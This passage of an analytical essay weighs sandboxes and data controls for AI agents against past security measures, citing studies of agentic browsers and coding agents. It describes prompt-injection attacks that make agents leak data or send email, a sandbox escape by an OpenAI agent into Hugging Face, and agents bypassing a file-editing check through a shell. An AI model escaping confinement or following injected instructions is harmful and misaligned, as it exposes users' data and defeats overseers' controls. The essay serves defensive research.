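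Chat memory can also carry information between sites. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it listed animals from pages they had visited earlier. In the same way, the agent could remember a false bank telephone number from a fraudulent page and later give it as an answer, even without a prompt injection.

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the researchers' reports. OpenAI declined the report it received on the grounds that it did not include a full prompt injection attack. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. In a later summary for the public, they advised caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

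### Attacks on other agentic browsers

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven browser extensions that add an agent to Chrome. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the process that displays a malicious page, the situation site isolation is meant to contain. In all nine products, the attacker could then give the agent orders or read private data the agent had stored. In one demonstration, the attacker obtained a confidential paper from a website for academic reviewers and sent emails in the victim's name.

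The attack is harder than prompt injection because the attacker needs a serious browser bug. But such bugs appear regularly, and if site isolation were working normally, the attacker would need another flaw to reach other sites. One extension in the study, Sider, had six million users. Lee and colleagues found products by searching the Chrome Web Store and popular open-source projects, so the failure of all nine does not mean that every agentic browser would fail.

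*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on several products. It does not name them because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. The agents gave false answers, revealed data from sites where the user was logged in, and signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled. In one test, a direct message on Instagram led an agent to reveal the names of the user's contacts. Without product names or a count of failed attempts, readers cannot tell how common these weaknesses were.

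### What the repairs would cost users

Some of the repairs would not make the agent harder to use. Lee and colleagues recommend that the agent check whether an instruction came from the user's panel or from a web page. The browser already records where each message came from, so developers can add this check without asking the user anything.

Preventing prompt injection is more difficult. Lee and colleagues also tested a defence that kept web content away from the part of the agent that makes plans and had a second model check each action. They tried it on BrowserOS and on Nanobrowser, one of the extensions:

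| Product | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 20% → 14% | 89% → 0% |
| Nanobrowser | 27% → 29% | 52% → 0% |

BrowserOS may have lost some ability because its planner could no longer see the page, but the difference of six tasks in 100 could also be due to chance. The attacks were simple attempts to make the agent visit a web address, so a more determined attacker might still get past the defence.

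Trail of Bits suggests running the agent in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins. This would stop an attacker from using the agent to open the user's email, but the user couldn't use it for that either without signing in again. Previews of everything the agent reads could help users spot malicious text, but Trail of Bits doubts that people would read long documents carefully.

Its longer-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that had read pages from one site could contact only that site, and an agent that had read pages from several could contact none. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the browser to summarise a news article and email the summary through Gmail. Once the agent had read the article, it could not contact Gmail, so the user would have to copy the summary across, which is much of the work they wanted the agent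 to do.

### Evidence of real harm

A single successful attack proves that a product has a weakness, but estimating the risk to users also requires knowing how many of them meet such an attack and how often it succeeds in ordinary use. None of the browser tests measured either. The success rates that Lee and colleagues reported come from simple attacks on test websites.

Anthropic used an AI model to grade harm in sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

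Some harm involves no attacker. Anthropic's internal log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. A sandbox that protects only the programmer's computer would not prevent this if the agent had permission to use the server.

Isolation matters most when the model does not refuse a malicious instruction. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. When the company repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the employee's cloud login details 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the theft.

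A strong enough agent may get past those limits too. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent system under evaluation found and exploited a series of flaws to escape its sandbox and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

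## Arguments for and against the comparison with AI agents

Most sandboxes for coding agents limit what an agent can do to a computer, while the tests of agentic browsers covered what an agent does with websites and accounts. Earlier security measures may be a better guide to one of these problems than to the other.

### The machine and the accounts

Confining the machine limits the files, commands and network connections an agent can use. Confining data and accounts limits which of the user's information the agent may combine and where it may send the result. An agent signed in to the user's email can forward a private contract to the wrong person even if it runs inside a perfect virtual machine.

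Restricting the machine an agent uses seems to limit the agent's work very little. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents, reports that people and agents doing tasks such as browsing and coding used about a quarter of the requests that programs can make to the operating system and touched a tiny fraction of the files. A sandbox could therefore block most of the rest without stopping those tasks.

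*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can use its owner's files and accounts, and on three similar agents that had sandboxes. Five of the attacks targeted the computer or the agent's own settings, for example by stealing stored passwords. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but they worked in only two of 15 cases on the other three agents. However, other attacks got all four agents to message people they should not have contacted and to reveal another user's conversations.

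Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, explain why a sandbox does not prevent this. A sandbox limits what the agent as a whole can do, but creates no levels of privilege inside it. Text from a web page goes into the same model as the user's request, and any action the model then takes carries the user's full authority within the sandbox. They looked for 116 standard operating-system mechanisms in agents and found that 65 were missing, most of them protections.

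### An agent that reads email and books a trip

A user might ask an agent to search their email for the dates of a conference, book a flight and send the itinerary to their manager.

| Step | Boundary the agent crosses | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches the inbox | Other people's messages join the user's request in the model's input | A message contains instructions for the agent |
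| 2. Follows a link to the conference website | From email to a site that the sender chose | The site is fake |
| 3. Checks the calendar for clashes | From a public event to private appointments | The agent now holds details it does not need |
| 4. Searches for flights | From email and calendar to a travel company | The agent passes on more than the dates |
| 5. Copies a passport number from a scan | From the computer's files to a website | The wrong site gets the number |
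| 6. Pays with a saved card | From reading to spending money | The agent buys a ticket the user did not want |
| 7. Emails the itinerary | From the travel site to another person | The agent writes to somebody else or attaches more |

A sandbox around the machine could affect step 5, where the agent opens a file. The other steps take place on websites, mostly in accounts the user has signed in to. Trail of Bits has proposed a rule that an agent that has read one site can contact only that site. This rule would end the task at step 2.

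A person booking the trip by hand crosses nearly all the same boundaries as the agent, but carries only the dates, a name and a passport number across them. The agent carries everything it has read, including any text an attacker planted.

Lawrence (2025), in *AI Injection Attacks*, gives a similar example of an agent that books a restaurant table, orders flowers and emails a reminder to the user's wife. Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, points out that an agent without the user's data and logins could do little harm but could not do this job. A word processor applet that could not save to disk had much the same problem.

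### Does the boundary suit the work?

A project folder suits a coding agent because programmers already keep each project in its own folder. Much work on the web also stays within one site. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 ordinary tasks written for a collection of 28 imitation websites, and 34 of them did not require moving data between sites.

The other 22 tasks (39%) involved cross-site work. The researchers included such tasks on purpose, so the percentage doesn't estimate how common they are in everyday use. Still, people probably delegate a larger share of their cross-site work than of their browsing in general, because copying things between sites is tedious.

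*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a compromise called SOPGuard, which tracks the site each piece of data came from and prompts the user before the agent writes it into a different site. In the researchers' tests, SOPGuard stopped every unauthorised transfer without a significant loss of function. In the travel example, it would prompt the user at least twice, once when the dates go to the travel company and once when the itinerary goes into an email.

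A boundary around each site can also be too loose. One site may contain both private messages and a public comment box, and a prompt injection can make the agent copy the messages into the comment box. Zverev and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model as soon as it reads hostile text. Under that assumption, between 53% and 73% of their attacks got past SOPGuard, depending on the model.

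Their own system, SPIDES, draws boundaries within pages. Website owners label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list who may read the private parts. SPIDES shows the agent a placeholder instead of untrusted or private text. A second model, which cannot take actions, can summarise the hidden text. If the agent needs to see the untrusted text, the user has to approve any later action that could do harm.

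SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks, and agents using it completed 67–86% of the ordinary tasks. With two of the five models tested, agents completed more tasks under SPIDES than under any other defence or with none. But SPIDES cannot always distinguish between recipients on the same site. In step 7, the user's email site might be able to write to both the manager's address and a thief's.

### Who writes the policy?

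Android's designers define a set of permissions, and each app's developer chooses from it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no app and no developer, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. Least privilege would allow the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box but do nothing else in the account, a policy nobody could have written before the user typed the request.

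If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy should change, but the agent has already read text written by strangers, which could influence the new permissions. Clearing the agent's memory avoids this risk but loses the work so far.

Least privilege also controls only what an agent can access, not what the agent does with it. An agent that publishes software may need a secret key for one server, but permission to read the key does not stop it from sending the key elsewhere. Software can label the key and track where it goes, but when a model reads several labelled items, nobody can tell which of them influenced its answer. The answer therefore has to carry all their labels, and after a long task nearly everything carries every label. SPIDES reduces this problem by preventing the model from reading labelled text.

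Requests in ordinary language could also help limit an agent's permissions. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies gave employees permissions by role because setting them for every task was impractical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose permissions before the agent starts. Noyan tested this on tasks from a fictional company with 15 possible permissions. Limits by department removed 28% of the unnecessary exposure, weighted by severity, and a small language model that read each task raised this to 84%.

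However, in 21 of 100 test tasks, the small model withheld a permission that the task needed, and a larger model did so in 11. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should make this mistake in fewer than 10% of tasks. An employee whose agent stopped that often would probably ask for broader permissions.

### Where software can enforce a policy

Browser agents act by clicking and typing. Useful rules about clicks are hard to write because clicking the same spot on the screen might open a message on one page and delete it on another. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried blocking an agent from going directly to the discussion site Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

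CELLMATE instead checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to request a page from a website or make the site do something. An order on Amazon ends with a request to place it, whatever the agent clicks on the way.

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's requests and what each one does.
2. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies in these terms, such as "allow an order if the total is at most a set amount".
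3. The user states a task. A language model that sees only the task and the available policies chooses the sites and the fewest policies that will do.
4. The user checks the choice and confirms it.
5. CELLMATE blocks every request that the chosen policies do not allow.

Three models chose exactly the right policies in 94–100% of test tasks, depending on the model and the kind of website. CELLMATE also blocked all 12 scripted attacks on GitLab. Each of these tests involved one site, and a mistake is more likely when a task involves several. If a model is right 97% of the time for one site and its mistakes are independent, it will be right for all four sites in a four-site task about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

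CELLMATE rejects requests that do not name a site, so the traveller would have to choose an airline instead of just asking for a flight. It also cannot prevent misuse of an action the policy allows. An agent with permission to send email could write to anyone, unless somebody had written a policy limiting the recipients.

### Chrome's sets of permitted origins

Google has designed a system for Chrome that sets a new boundary for every task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, starts from the fact that agents have to work across websites, for example to collect ingredients from one site and fill a shopping cart on another. The design, called Agent Origin Sets, works like this:

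1. The user gives the agent a task, and a planning model proposes the origins it needs.
2. A separate gating function, which never sees untrusted web content, decides which of them are relevant.
3. It puts each approved origin in one of two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones.
4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model. If a page contains an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated origin, the agent does not see it.
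5. If the agent wants to visit a new origin, another model checks whether it is relevant before Chrome opens it. Chrome also limits web addresses that the model has written itself to known public ones, because an address can contain stolen data.
6. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to stop before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

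In the travel example, the agent could only read the conference website but could both read and write on the travel site. A hostile advertisement could not reach the agent, and the agent could not open the user's bank website. This policy is much closer to what the user wants than a ban on crossing between sites, and the user does not have to write it.

But email also has to be read-writable, because the agent must send the itinerary. Anyone who can email the user could include an instruction, and the agent could carry it out by sending a message from the same site. The set of origins would not prevent this, so the user would have to notice something wrong when Chrome asked for confirmation.

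The first version simplified the design by tracking only the read-writable set. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found weeks later that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites. Parker expected to adjust the system to reduce "unnecessary friction" once Google saw how it affected real tasks, but gave no figures on how often it interrupts people or stops a task. Meng and colleagues consider the two sets too coarse, because permission to write on a shopping site covers both filling a cart and paying for it.

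### Instructions and data in the same text

Processors can mark part of a computer's memory as data that must never run as a program. This stops many attacks that hide a program in a document. Language models have no reliable equivalent because they read instructions and data as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues call this a harder version of the same problem in processors. They recommend labelling untrusted data with its source and having software outside the model check the agent's actions.

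Christodorescu and colleagues add that a complete separation would make agents less useful, because agents often need to follow instructions that they find while working. An email from the conference might tell attendees to register before booking a hotel, and a good agent would do so, but a fraudulent email might tell them to book through a particular link. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and how much it changes the task.

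An agent that ignored every such instruction could still be misled by false information, such as a wrong date for the conference. Isolation cannot solve this problem, but it did not solve the problem for people either, who still have to recognise a fake bank themselves. For this kind of error, it is fairer to compare an agent with a careful person than with a perfect one.

### Who pays?

Vendors can do much of the work of confining AI agents. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files. The user does not have to set up the sandbox or give up memory on their own computer to run it.

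Controls on data do not seem to need much computing power either. SOPGuard added 2–6% to running time. CELLMATE added 7–15% to the time for a series of page loads, at most about two seconds on top of 14. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party add-ons apart, added less than 30% on most queries tested. Users may not notice the smaller delays, since they already wait for the model.

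Most of the extra work would fall to website owners, who would have to write CELLMATE's sitemaps or SPIDES's labels and update them whenever the site changed. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab functions by hand and compare the work to writing documentation. Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to those that many sites already provide for blind users. But the work would mainly protect the sites' visitors, as adopting HTTPS did when few small sites had it.

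Meng and colleagues argue against a rival plan that would require every site to offer special tools for agents, noting that HTTPS took about two decades to reach most websites. The same argument applies to sitemaps. They expect each site's own developers or security team to write its sitemap, though trusted outsiders could supply the policies. They also propose tools that would generate sitemaps automatically, which might help sitemaps spread as Let's Encrypt helped certificates spread.

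SPIDES required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for the less secure SOPGuard. With SPIDES, a person who delegated one task a day would see about 13 requests a week, whereas the median Chrome user saw fewer than one HTTP warning a week. Chrome's engineers reduced the memory that site isolation used by letting pages from the same site share a process, but approvals are harder to combine when each concerns a different transfer.

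Zverev and colleagues also assumed a user who approves every safe request and refuses every dangerous one. In Anthropic's test, fewer than one person in seven rejected a plainly dangerous command. SPIDES would therefore be less secure with real users than the experiment suggests, unless its requests were much easier to judge.

### Is protection on by default?

Several coding agents already have a sandbox on by default. Browser makers are in a good position to turn on protections by default for agents on the web. Google (2026) announced that it was bringing auto browse, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, to Chrome. Google has already turned on site isolation for nearly all desktop users, and it could also turn on origin sets for all users of this agent.

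But vendors have a reason to keep the defaults loose. Lawrence argues that AI companies give their agents more and more power because each fears losing customers to a less cautious rival. OpenClaw fits this account. Its default settings failed against all 16 attacks by Pirch and colleagues, yet within months it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pirch and colleagues did not test whether people chose it because it had so few restrictions.

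Site isolation faced less competitive pressure than restrictions on AI agents do, because users lost almost nothing when Chrome turned it on. If an agent refuses to book a trip that a rival would book, the user notices the refusal immediately but doesn't see the extra protection.

### When the agent looks for a way around

Earlier sandboxes also had to withstand hostile programs, so escape attempts by confined software aren't new. An agent, though, can try to escape while doing ordinary work for its user, without an outside attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that agents may try to evade a security policy because they tend to reach a measured goal by unintended means. An agent that finds a folder closed may treat this as an obstacle to finishing the task.

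In tests of coding agents, Li and colleagues found that an agent could use a command shell to make a change that its file-editing tool had blocked, because the check was in the tool and did not cover everything the agent ran. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated did not stay isolated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

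Operating systems and virtual machines enforce their limits from outside, whatever the program inside tries to do, which is a good reason to put an agent's limits there instead of in its instructions. But every such system has flaws, and a more capable agent will find more of them. Vendors would then have to repair flaws faster and give agents less access to anything outside those limits, so users would lose more functionality.

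### How much past cases can predict

The comparison relies on nine measures: HTTPS, site isolation, memory-safe languages, passkeys, encrypted messaging, phone sandboxes, PGP, applets and Qubes OS. Even if each of the four questions had a yes or no answer, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of answers, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The history doesn't show whether a measure with one of the other seven combinations would remove the trade-off. At least 2⁷ = 128 different rules would therefore fit all nine cases but give different predictions for a new measure with one of those combinations.

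These cases are not a random sample, since they are famous because they spread or because they failed conspicuously. A protection that a company tried and quietly dropped before release leaves little trace, so the list probably includes too few failures.

Several of the successes also depended on the same few companies. Google, for example, played a large part in HTTPS, site isolation, Android's sandbox, Android's move to Rust, and passkeys. Control of a widely used platform might therefore explain the results as well as any of the four questions does. That would be a reason for optimism about agents, because some of the same companies make them.

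Hindsight also affects the answers. Site isolation now seems to follow a natural boundary, but an observer who saw research browsers break existing pages in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that the web did not divide neatly enough for isolation. Observers of agents today may likewise mistake unfinished engineering for a permanent obstacle.

Whether a security measure succeeded depends on the date and on how people count successes. In 2015, about 20 years after HTTPS appeared, it carried less than half of Chrome's page loads and would have been a doubtful success. Passkeys accounted for 26% of sign-ins at the companies in the FIDO Alliance's index, which could count as either success or failure. PGP failed to spread while encrypted messaging succeeded, although both served the same purpose.

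The reasons these trade-offs shrank are more useful for the comparison than the number of successes. Let's Encrypt could automate certificates because a program can check who controls a domain. Chrome could separate websites because the same-origin policy already defined what each site could read. Neither system needed information about what the user was trying to do. A sandbox that confines an agent to a project folder also needs little of that information, but software that decides whether a travel company may see a calendar depends on it.

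### What evidence would settle it

A vendor could test isolation for agents by turning it on for a random half of its users, as Google did in its trial of site isolation. Agent isolation would belong with HTTPS and site isolation if, after several months, those users finished nearly as many tasks as the others, including tasks that involve several accounts. Those users would also have to see few approval requests and seldom turn the protection off, and attackers who had time to study the system would have to fail most of the time.

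Agents would belong with Qubes OS and applets if people routinely gave them access to everything to get work done, or if vendors removed limits to keep up with rivals. The same would be true if strict isolation survived mainly in places like banks and newsrooms, where a break-in does unusual harm.

Usage figures alone could be misleading. A vendor can eliminate approvals and complete every task by letting the agent act without restrictions, and the figures would look much like those of a successful sandbox. The trial would therefore need to include attacks.

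It would also need to measure the machine and the accounts separately. For the machine, a random survey of people who use coding agents would be a good start. In Prasakis's informal survey, 38% ran a sandbox. If the figure in a random sample were near 90%, and few people turned the sandbox off, sandboxing would belong with the measures that spread. For accounts, the travel example would be a reasonable test if real users tried it with their own email and some of the messages came from an attacker.
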